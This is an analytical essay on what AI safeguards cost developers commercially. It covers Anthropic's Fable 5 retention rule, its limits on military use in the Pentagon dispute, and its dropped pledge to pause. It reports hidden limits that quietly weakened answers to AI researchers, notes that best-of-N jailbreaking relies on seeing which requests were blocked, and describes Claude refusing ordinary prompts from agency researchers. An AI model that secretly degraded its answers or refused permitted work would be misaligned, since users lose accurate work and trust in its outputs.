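Anthropic's defenders could say that EFS, like a well-retrained classifier, made a safeguard less burdensome for customers without weakening it. The June rule was meant to find attacks spread over many requests, and EFS does that. Anthropic charges nothing, and customers pay their cloud provider for storage, which Anthropic expects to be an insignificant expense. Customers also give up almost no privacy.

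How convincing this is depends on the baseline. Before June, nobody could search across a ZDR customer's conversations. Since November, automated software has been able to do so whenever the customer uses Anthropic's best public model. The protection of outsiders has therefore grown since before June, but it has shrunk compared with the rule of July and August, because Anthropic's reviewers have lost access and eligible customers' conversations went unsearched for about twelve weeks.

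The unpopular June rule may also have been a necessary step towards the later version that customers accepted. Without it, banks could have kept using Fable under zero retention and would have had little reason to spend months helping Anthropic design a monitoring system. If the rule was necessary, a company willing to annoy its customers for a summer can bring about a safeguard they accept, which lends some support to the idea of a race to the top. OpenAI planned its own cross-request monitoring for zero-retention customers within ten weeks of Anthropic's rule, but it had its own security worries that summer and might have built the system anyway.

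This does not much support the view that protecting outsiders costs little. Anthropic believed that the original safeguard threatened its sales, and it revised the safeguard within three months. EFS survived because engineers found a way to separate detection from access to the data. Not every third-party safeguard has such a solution. For example, a lab that refuses to help with weapons can't resolve a customer's objection by giving the customer control.

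AI companies are also still competing on privacy. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing private inference, which would keep even the company's own systems from exposing prompts and answers while processing them. Safety software could in principle run inside this sealed environment. If it couldn't, customers would be asking for a form of privacy that also rules out the classifiers.

### Why businesses spent little on Fable 5

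Anthropic's fear of losing sales doesn't prove that it lost many. The best public evidence comes from Ramp, a payments company whose records show what American businesses spend on AI. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models. Fable 5 accounted for 8.0 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older and cheaper model, accounted for 28.0 percent.

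Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives Fable 5 a larger share, 11.4 percent of spending on Anthropic's models over roughly the same month. The difference may come from what each percentage includes, since the ten models on Willison's list add up to only 63 percent, and Fable 5 accounts for 12.7 percent of the spending on those ten. Both figures are low for a company's most capable model.

The retention rule is unlikely to be the main cause. Suppose that Fable 5 would otherwise have matched Opus 4.8's share, and that customers with ZDR bought none of it. Then

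actual share = share without the rule × (1 − ZDR customers' share of spending)

and 8.0 = 28.0 × (1 − x) gives x ≈ 0.71. Customers with ZDR would have to account for 71 percent of the spending in Ramp's records, which is hard to believe of an arrangement that requires Anthropic's individual approval. If they accounted for 20 percent, the rule would have reduced Fable 5's share from 10 percent to 8.

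Price explains more. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens, about twice the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by Ramp's calculation. It made up 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic but 11.4 percent of their spending, so each token cost about twice the average for Anthropic's other models. Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times that analysts and Anthropic's investors mainly blamed the price and the fact that older models could do most of the work. Investors might prefer that explanation to one about company policy, but Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, also blamed the price in his letter, which didn't mention retention.

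Fable 5 faced competition from GPT-5.6, which arrived in July and sold well, and from Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July. Within about a month, businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. Opus 5 was cheaper, and Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* noted that Anthropic had decided not to impose the retention requirement on it. Businesses could have chosen Opus 5 for the price, the privacy or both.

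The American government also interrupted Fable 5's launch. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground* says the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw the model almost immediately over national security concerns tied to export controls, and approved its return on 1 July. 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів* says the order suspended access for foreign customers. Either way, the July figures cover a period when American businesses could buy the model but had little time to test it. The delay can't explain why Fable 5's share was still only about 11 percent in late August.

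Hammond's article also attributes to Kharazian the claim that the Trump administration imposed the data-retention rules. Anthropic's statements contradict this. The company wrote, "we introduced 30-day data retention starting with Fable 5", and in its risk report called the rule "our plan" and "a decision". The rule took effect on launch day, before the government made Anthropic withdraw the model. If the government had required retention for advanced models in general, OpenAI could hardly have advertised zero retention in August, and Anthropic could not have exempted customers on its own authority in September. Kharazian, or Hammond in paraphrasing him, probably confused the retention rule with the withdrawal, which happened in the same month.

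The mistake matters because Anthropic chose this rule alone, and so carried the whole competitive cost.

How much Anthropic lost is still uncertain. A customer who refused Fable 5 and bought Opus 4.8 still paid Anthropic, though at a lower price. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind quoted by 24tv.ua, made a similar point about low sales of Fable 5 in general, saying that Anthropic cares about total spending on all its models. In Ramp's records, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent, while the share paying OpenAI rose by 0.23 points, to 39.7 percent. Since the retention rule was in force all month, these figures give some support to the view that protecting outsiders costs little.

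But Ramp's customers are the wrong group for measuring the damage. Kharazian says the sample behind the Fable figures leans towards technology firms. The companies that objected most were large banks, hospitals and law firms, which are probably underrepresented in Ramp's records relative to their spending. Losing one of its five largest customers over retention might have cost Anthropic more than everything visible in Ramp's data, and outsiders would not have known why the customer left.

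Later sales won't show which of these causes was responsible. On 1 September, the day it announced EFS, Anthropic also cut the price of cached input (text the model has already processed) by 75 percent, according to Axios. It estimated that typical users would pay 25 percent less for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, and it loosened the security classifiers in the same release. If Fable sales had jumped that month, any of the three changes could have been the cause. Prices were also falling across the market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that businesses' average price per million tokens had dropped 41 percent from its March peak, to $0.68.

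### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with limits on its use for AI research that customers could not see being applied. By second-hand accounts, the limits affected about 0.03 percent of traffic, and Anthropic made them visible within about a day. TokenKarma mentions a discussion on the forum Hacker News of Anthropic's apology for invisible guardrails, apparently the same limits. It adds that the classifiers still behaved as before, which would mean Anthropic disclosed the restriction but kept it in place. The exact figure, the timing and the reason for the limits are unconfirmed.

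Whether these were third-party safeguards depends on the reason for them. A lab might restrict help with AI research because it fears that models could speed up the development of more dangerous ones, which would protect outsiders. It might also want to stop rivals from using its best model to catch up. The same classifier could serve both purposes, and a lab that keeps using its own unrestricted model for research gains an advantage whatever its motive.

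Anthropic's defences against copying also serve both outsiders and the company itself. A rival can train its own model on thousands of another model's answers, a practice called distillation. According to rud.is, Anthropic has a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite much of the text that Fable 5 produces between steps of a long task, so that a copier learns less from it. In Anthropic's tests, this clearly reduced what a copied model gained in programming and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. Outsiders benefit if copying fails, because a copy would lack Anthropic's classifiers, but the benefit to Anthropic is more certain because it keeps its lead.

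These defences change a large share of the text between steps, but they probably lose few sales because customers care mostly about the finished work. The hidden research limits triggered very rarely, yet still led to an apology. This suggests that a safeguard can be costly to the business even if it rarely triggers.

One reason is that the limits are concentrated on AI researchers, as the weapons classifiers are on biologists. If AI researchers send 1 percent of requests and all the limits fall on them, a limit that affects 0.03 percent of requests overall affects 3 percent of theirs. AI researchers also write reviews, run public tests and advise their employers on which model to buy.

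Secrecy adds a cost that the trigger rate doesn't capture. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model. One who gets a quietly weakened answer may conclude that an idea doesn't work, or publish a test score that is too low. Once people learn that this can happen, they have reason to doubt answers that the safeguard never touched. If one customer in 500 left over that doubt, the developer would lose 0.2 percent of its customers, about seven times the share of traffic that the limits affected. The formula for competitive cost needs a further term for a hidden safeguard:

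competitive cost = overhead + trigger rate × loss per trigger + chance of discovery × loss of trust among all customers

The last term doesn't shrink when the trigger rate falls. The good ratings for partial compliance in the refusal experiments don't reflect it, because those answers never mentioned that anything was missing.

Secrecy can also make a safeguard work better, which may be why a lab would choose it. Someone using best-of-N jailbreaking needs to know which attempts failed, and a visible block reveals this. If the limits did protect outsiders, showing them to customers made them somewhat easier to get around. Honest researchers gained more from the change than they lost, since they could now tell a blocked request from a bad answer. But as with the retention rule, customers got a safeguard they could accept, and attackers may have got one that is easier to study.

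## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Earlier in 2026, before the dispute over data retention, Anthropic refused to give up two limits on military use, even after the American government threatened to punish it. The conflict over these limits is unusually well documented for one about contract terms, because Anthropic sued and both sides had to submit evidence to the courts.

### Two limits on military use

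American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

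Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

National security agencies use Claude Gov models, which lack the classifiers that can block requests in the commercial version. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. The two limits were therefore promises in a contract, which the Pentagon could have broken without Anthropic knowing.

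The limits therefore cost Anthropic very little. They required no extra computing, and Dario Amodei wrote in February that, to Anthropic's knowledge, they had not held back the military's use of Claude. For about two years, the limits met both conditions for a safeguard to survive under the fair-weather reading.

The surveillance limit is a third-party safeguard because it protects people whom the government might watch. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei pointed out that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that forbade only illegal surveillance would still allow this, which is why the disagreement over "lawful" uses mattered so much.

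The weapons limit partly protects the buyer. Amodei mainly argued that current models are too unreliable to choose targets on their own and would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He also wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic could therefore drop the limit once models improve, and doing so would be consistent with its reasons for having it.

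### From negotiation to punishment

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, one of its AI platforms. It told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

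The Pentagon had a serious objection to Anthropic's position. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the limits only if officials called the company in real time for permission. A commander who might have to phone a supplier during an operation has good reason to buy elsewhere. AEI, a conservative think tank, judged the Pentagon's concerns legitimate but its process seriously flawed. The Pentagon penalised Anthropic 53 days into the 180 it had allowed for renegotiating contracts.

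Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude and said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

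Amodei refused publicly on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic answered that no punishment would change its position on either limit.

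The formal letter, dated 3 March, covered much less than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Microsoft, Google and Amazon read it the same way and kept offering Claude for other work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic sues the US government over its Pentagon blacklist*.

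The government acted inconsistently. On 4 March, the day the letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. The military kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war. By April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model. These contradictions helped Anthropic in court and suggest that the Pentagon found Claude hard to replace.

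### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The district court in California considered a designation under a defence procurement law, as well as Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security.

On 26 March, Lin blocked the penalties before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the appeals judges expected Anthropic to suffer some irreparable harm. They gave more weight to the military's wartime needs than to what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC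 v. United States Department of War*.

In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but objected to the penalties, such as telling defence contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how the two rulings can be consistent. The California case depended on a law that requires evidence of hostile intent, and nobody showed that Anthropic had such intent. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 law covers an unreliable product regardless of its maker's intent. The dissenting judge thought that both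 laws require hostile intent.

The majority's reasoning matters for any developer whose models refuse requests, because part of its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. The agency was almost certainly the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff using the commercial version of Claude in 2025 had some prompts refused. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. Even so, a few blocked prompts at a health agency later helped the Pentagon justify excluding Anthropic from military work. The earlier estimate of one cent to about $1.10 lost per trigger doesn't account for losses like this.

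Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, also quotes the majority's view that the President and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks. This is also the best general argument against Anthropic's limits, because voters can remove a president but have no say over the terms a private company sets. But Amodei was objecting to surveillance that existing law doesn't prevent, and the people under surveillance wouldn't know to complain.

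On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warned that federal contractors who rely on Claude still face legal and operational risk.

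Michael told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his complaint that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have meant restrictions that Anthropic had agreed to drop during the negotiations, which ended without a contract.

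### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's executives estimated the damage in declarations filed with its lawsuits. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists most of their figures. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds an estimate from unnamed insiders.

| Business at risk | Amount | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200m over two years | Contract ceiling |
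| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150m a year | Anthropic's head of public sector |
| All public sector business expected in 2026 | Over $500m a year | Anthropic's head of public sector |
| A partner's switch to a rival for work with the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100m in expected sales | Anthropic's commercial chief |
| Disrupted talks with financial institutions | About $180m | Anthropic's commercial chief |
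| Anthropic's whole business in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | Anthropic's finance chief |
| Government and related contracts in coming years | Tens of billions | Unnamed insiders |

Some of these figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The executives also had reason to describe the worst case, because Anthropic had to show that waiting would do serious harm to get a judge to act quickly. Lin blocked most of the penalties 17 days after Anthropic sued, so much of the damage the executives feared may never have happened.

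The Pentagon's own business was small for Anthropic. In mid-February the company's run rate was $14 billion, so losing $150 million a year would have cost it about 1 percent. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress, note that the run rate had passed $47 billion by May. It grew by roughly $370 million a day, which made up for the lost Pentagon contracts in less than half a day. Anthropic's prospectus put government agency contracts at less than 1 percent of revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

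The dispute could be the reason the share was small, since annual recurring revenue from the public sector had quadrupled between December and January. But even the full $500 million a year that was expected would have been about 0.7 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. It could have become a larger share only if government sales had greatly exceeded the company's forecast of several billion dollars over the next five years.

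The greater danger was that other customers would leave. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic about the designation. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company halved a $10 million one because of the Pentagon "situation". Neither is known to have objected to the limits. A payments company has no use for autonomous weapons, so allowing them wouldn't have made Claude more useful to it. Such customers were worried about being associated with a company that the government had attacked.

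The constraint asymmetry is the claim that buyers leave for a product that suits them better, as the Pentagon did. It doesn't describe this kind of loss. Hegseth tried to order thousands of other companies to boycott Anthropic, which a private buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can't do. The figures in the billions therefore mostly measure the cost of angering a government, and are weak evidence of the cost of competing with a less restrictive rival.

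Developers still have to consider that cost when they decide whether to keep a limit. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A small supplier that sells mainly to the government would risk much more than Anthropic did by refusing such a demand.

The loss Anthropic expected is a better measure of its willingness to pay than the loss it ended up with. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei refused. If "multiple billions" meant at least $2 billion, Anthropic was risking at least 14 percent of its run rate at the time, with no assurance that a judge would intervene. Its finance chief gave the "multiple billions" estimate only after the designation, but the company must have known in February that the threat was serious.

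Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He gave no breakdown of the figure. The cutoff is weaker evidence of concern for outsiders because it also kept Anthropic's models away from potential competitors.

### What the refusal earned

Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, the day after the President's order. Harris and Cho say the government's actions appear to have contributed to the app's rise. They also cite reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

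How much this was worth depends on how many of the new users paid and how long they stayed. Harris and Cho date the top position only to that Saturday, and a few days of heavy downloading can put an app first. At an assumed price of $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed

$150 million ÷ ($20 × 12) = 625,000

new subscribers, all staying for a year, to replace the lost Pentagon business. If they cancelled after three months, it would have needed 2.5 million. And if one new user in 20 paid, 625,000 subscribers would have required 12.5 million new users. Those numbers aren't absurd for the most popular app in the country, but they are far more than a weekend at the top of a chart can establish.

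Anthropic earns most of its revenue from large businesses, so a consumer surge of that size would matter less than the opinion of a few corporate buyers. The dispute frightened some of those buyers. Others may have admired the refusal, but the executives had no reason to mention that in declarations about harm.

Anthropic also won support from its rivals' employees. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers had asked for similar limits on military use of Gemini, Google's model, before the deadline. After Anthropic sued, 37 researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting it, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. This is some evidence for the race to the top, and keeping the limits probably made it easier for Anthropic to hire and retain people like these.

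Much of the other support for Anthropic was opposition to the government's punishment of it. Trade associations, civil liberties groups and 149 former judges also backed Anthropic in court, and they could have written their briefs just as easily if it had refused over price. Someone who thinks the military should have autonomous weapons could still object to the government blacklisting a company for arguing about them.

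By February, giving in would also have harmed Anthropic. Amodei had called the limits essential to the company's founding purpose, and many of its staff had joined because of that purpose. OpenAI's employees criticised their company for its deal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted it had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Anthropic could have expected a worse reaction if it had publicly given in.

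This supports the view that protecting outsiders costs little, because a developer known for caution may lose less by keeping a limit than by dropping it. The argument is much weaker for limits the public hasn't heard of. The two limits had been in Anthropic's Pentagon terms from the start, but the company saw no surge of users until the President attacked it on social media. Anthropic also agreed to drop other restrictions during the private negotiations, which drew no comparable public reaction. It may have had good reasons, since some rules written for the public make little sense for an army, but customers had no chance to reward or punish the choice.

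Anthropic had already refused in private to drop the two limits before newspapers reported the dispute in January. Quietly accepting the Pentagon's terms before then would have done it little harm outside the company. Publicity therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic first kept the limits, and its early refusal is some evidence of conviction.

### What rival suppliers agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. By 1 May, the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had an interest in making the change look easy, but even a smaller move would show that it could switch suppliers in a few months.

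It is harder to tell whether the other suppliers kept similar limits. Hegseth's January order required an "any lawful use" clause in every such contract, and he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He wrote the memo on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so his opinion needs checking against the contract.

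A contract protects outsiders mainly when it forbids something the law allows. A promise not to conduct illegal surveillance would add little protection, because the law already binds the government. A promise not to assemble legally purchased records into profiles of Americans would go further, and would match Anthropic's limit. A supplier could also accept "any lawful use" in its contract but train its model to refuse some requests. That would protect outsiders too, but the D.C. Circuit treated Claude's refusals as a reason to exclude it, so the supplier would risk the same treatment.

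If the rivals accepted broader terms, the Pentagon's AI became less restricted even though Anthropic never changed its rules. Suppose a supplier scores 2 for keeping both limits and 0 for keeping neither, and that before the dispute Anthropic did 60 percent of the Pentagon's AI work and suppliers with neither limit did the rest. The average score, weighted by share of work, was then 1.2. If two-thirds of Anthropic's work moved to those suppliers, its share fell to 20 percent and the average to 0.4. The whole decline falls under the first term of Price's equation, which measures the effect of work shifting between suppliers. Anthropic's total sales were rising at the time.

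The refusal therefore protected outsiders less than its cost might suggest. People the Pentagon might watch or attack are no safer if it uses another company's model for the same purpose. The refusal may have delayed such uses, since insiders cited by Axios thought rivals needed months to match Claude in warfare. It also drew public attention to the gap in surveillance law, which only Congress can close.

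Claude's capability gave Anthropic more room to refuse. The Pentagon kept using Claude during a war after denouncing the company, and Michael kept negotiating after his colleagues had announced the penalty. A supplier with an ordinary model would have had less bargaining power and probably less public attention. This fits the fair-weather reading, and technical superiority was one of the favourable conditions.

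The case contradicts the literal fair-weather reading, that Anthropic keeps its limits only when they are untested or inexpensive. The Pentagon's demands conflicted with the limits, Anthropic expected keeping them to be expensive, and it has kept them for at least nine months since the ultimatum. However, it has given up a large contract to keep a limit only once. In the month of the refusal, it also dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, so it may not keep all its other limits as firmly.

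A harder test would be a request for a looser safeguard from one of Anthropic's five largest customers, which spend on average about 15 times what Anthropic expected to lose in annual Pentagon business. Such a customer could ask during an ordinary contract negotiation, without a televised deadline or a lawsuit, and leave quietly if Anthropic refused.

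## The dropped pledge to pause, and the models held back anyway

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that contained its best-known promise to outsiders, made in 2023, to stop building or releasing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. That same day, Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the new policy must have taken weeks to write.

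A promise to pause is an extreme case of the formula for competitive cost. It adds almost no overhead and rarely takes effect, but a lab that stopped training while its rivals continued could lose much of its business.

### The promise of 2023

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which sometimes gave information about weapons but not reliably enough to be useful. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Each level required protection against theft of the model and against misuse by customers.

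Anthropic then committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government proposals, called this perhaps the most notable part of the policy. A footnote added that if other companies' models created a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to do so.

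The promise affected the company before any of its models reached level 3. In 2023, Anthropic advised other developers to let missed safety deadlines delay their training and product launches, and said its own security and testing teams had needed to hire heavily to be ready in time. It put the level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025 and credits the policy with pushing it to develop its weapons classifiers. Hardly any customer wanted the classifiers, but the company built them because it feared delaying its own launches.

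By then Anthropic had made the promise more detailed and easier to keep. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) said that if required safeguards were missing, the company would first take interim measures, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model in one subject. Fable 5's fallback is one such measure. Anthropic would choose whichever safe enough measures changed customers' experience least. It would withdraw the model, or delete it where the danger was theft, only if the interim measures failed. It would also pause the training of any new model at least as capable as one it could not yet secure.

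Another footnote reversed the 2023 position. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The exception for competitors therefore predates the rewrite that brought it wide attention by at least nine months.

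### The wording of February 2026

Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), moved the competitors from a footnote to the centre of the policy.

| | 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop | Whenever safeguards lag behind capability | When it can't secure a model or find adequate interim measures | In two situations, both defined by what competitors are doing |
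| Key words | "we commit to pause" | "we will pause training" | "delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | No excuse for Anthropic | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Decides whether the commitment applies |
| Strictest safeguards | Binding on Anthropic | Binding on Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |

The policy's two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A further commitment, to match rivals' better safeguards, has no such limit. Anthropic described three situations:

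- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.
- A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will try hard to match the safeguard, but won't necessarily delay anything.

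Anthropic would lose little ground to rivals in all three situations, because it either has a lead to spare, bears the same burden as they do, or can copy a measure that is easy to adopt. The list leaves out a close race with at least one careless rival, where a pause would set Anthropic back most, and Anthropic does not promise to pause there. Anthropic, a safety-branded lab, thus adopted something close to the fair-weather reading as the rule for its own most burdensome safeguard.

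The new wording also shifts the burden of proof. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to justify an exception, whereas now it needs enough evidence about its rivals before a commitment to delay takes effect. It concedes that it often won't have that evidence.

Anthropic still promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will keep its protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before and publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic (2026) said it had put the level 3 safeguards, which cover these weapons, in place "at reasonable costs", but that this might not remain true at higher levels.

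### Would a lone pause protect anyone?

The announcement gave three reasons for the change. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, but that didn't prove they could help make a weapon, and slower laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had come out. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND, a research institute, had written that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

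In the policy, Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It gave up the pledge because of a disadvantage it expected, before the pledge had lost it any customers.

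The argument has a real basis, as invented numbers can show. Suppose five labs each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one of the five labs pauses and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls from 9.6 percent to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 percent. But if the other four divide the paused lab's business equally, and their risk rises in proportion, each lab's risk goes from 2 to 2.5 percent. The total is then 1 − 0.975⁴, or 9.6 percent, so the pause costs one company a great deal of revenue without making anyone safer.

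That result depends on the assumption that risk follows sales. If the danger comes mainly from training more capable models, having fewer labs at the frontier reduces it, whoever serves the customers. A pause might also make rivals feel less hurried, as a convincing commitment to caution does in the University of Chicago model. Anthropic's pledge came closer to such a commitment than anything another large lab had made, but rivals had reason to doubt it because the board could always change the policy.

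In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its continued development passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do beneficial work. One danger of this reasoning is that any lab that believes it is more responsible than its rivals can use it, and if all of them do, none will stop development.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He still preferred an open retreat to a promise that the company would break quietly just before a release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's. If they were copying Anthropic, as the race to the top predicts, they could also copy its retreat.

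### What keeping the pledge might have cost

Suppose a lab's revenue normally grows 40 percent a quarter, slightly slower than Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, and that a pause stops this growth completely. Compared with the size it would otherwise have reached, the lab's size is

relative size = 1 ÷ 1.4^(length of the pause in quarters)

After two weeks the lab is about 5 percent smaller than it would have been. After six months it is 49 percent smaller, and after a year 74 percent.

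These are high estimates because customers can keep buying existing models during a pause. When computing power is scarce, a lab can use the capacity freed from training to serve more customers. But a long pause could drive away researchers and leave the lab with older models when it resumed, and it would still have to pay for the noncancellable computing contracts described earlier.

Even a small chance of such a pause is expensive. If a lab had a 5 percent chance each year of having to stop for six months, its expected loss would be 0.05 × 49%, or about 2.5 percent of its size, each year. The latest weapons classifiers probably cost much less, even though they act on requests every day.

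### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, sets the safeguards that models need once they reach certain dangerous abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

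The clause is usefully narrower than Anthropic's 2025 footnote because it applies only after a rival releases a system, which everyone can see. Under the footnote, Anthropic could have acted on a belief that a rival was about to pass a threshold. OpenAI would also have to announce the change, so the public would know that a safeguard had loosened and why.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because a rival's release makes it easier to satisfy. Once a rival has released a dangerous system with poor safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse AI can use that system, so a second poorly protected one adds less risk than the first did. Only the requirement to remain more protective than the rival sets a lower limit on safeguards, and that limit depends on the careless rival's own standards.

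Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 on a strictness scale, and a rival releases a high-risk model with safeguards that score 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. Other labs with similar clauses could also move to 5. The market's average strictness would then fall even though no customer had changed supplier, and the entire decline would belong to the second term of Price's equation.

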